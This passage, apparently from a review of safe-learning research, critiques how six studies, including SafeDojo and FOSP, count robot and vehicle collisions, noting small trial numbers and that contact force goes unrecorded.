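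Two of these six studies, SafeDojo and FOSP, counted contacts on physical hardware, in both cases between a robot arm and blocks or a box on a table. SafeDojo's hardware test had 50 trials per method, and FOSP's had 60 after fine-tuning. The two driving studies counted collisions in simulated or replayed traffic, and the two language-agent studies reported success rates as their main results.

That is enough to show that one method collides much less than another, but not that either is safe. A laboratory would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a collision to establish with 95% confidence that a robot collides in fewer than one trial in a thousand. At the rates in these studies, a collision would occur within the first few dozen trials.

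Both robot studies also count brushing against a box the same as knocking it off the table, and *SafeDojo* lists the missing information about force and distance among its limitations. A policy that meets a limit on this count might touch things rarely but hard. To find out, researchers would have to record the force of each contact, including in trials where the robot failed its task.
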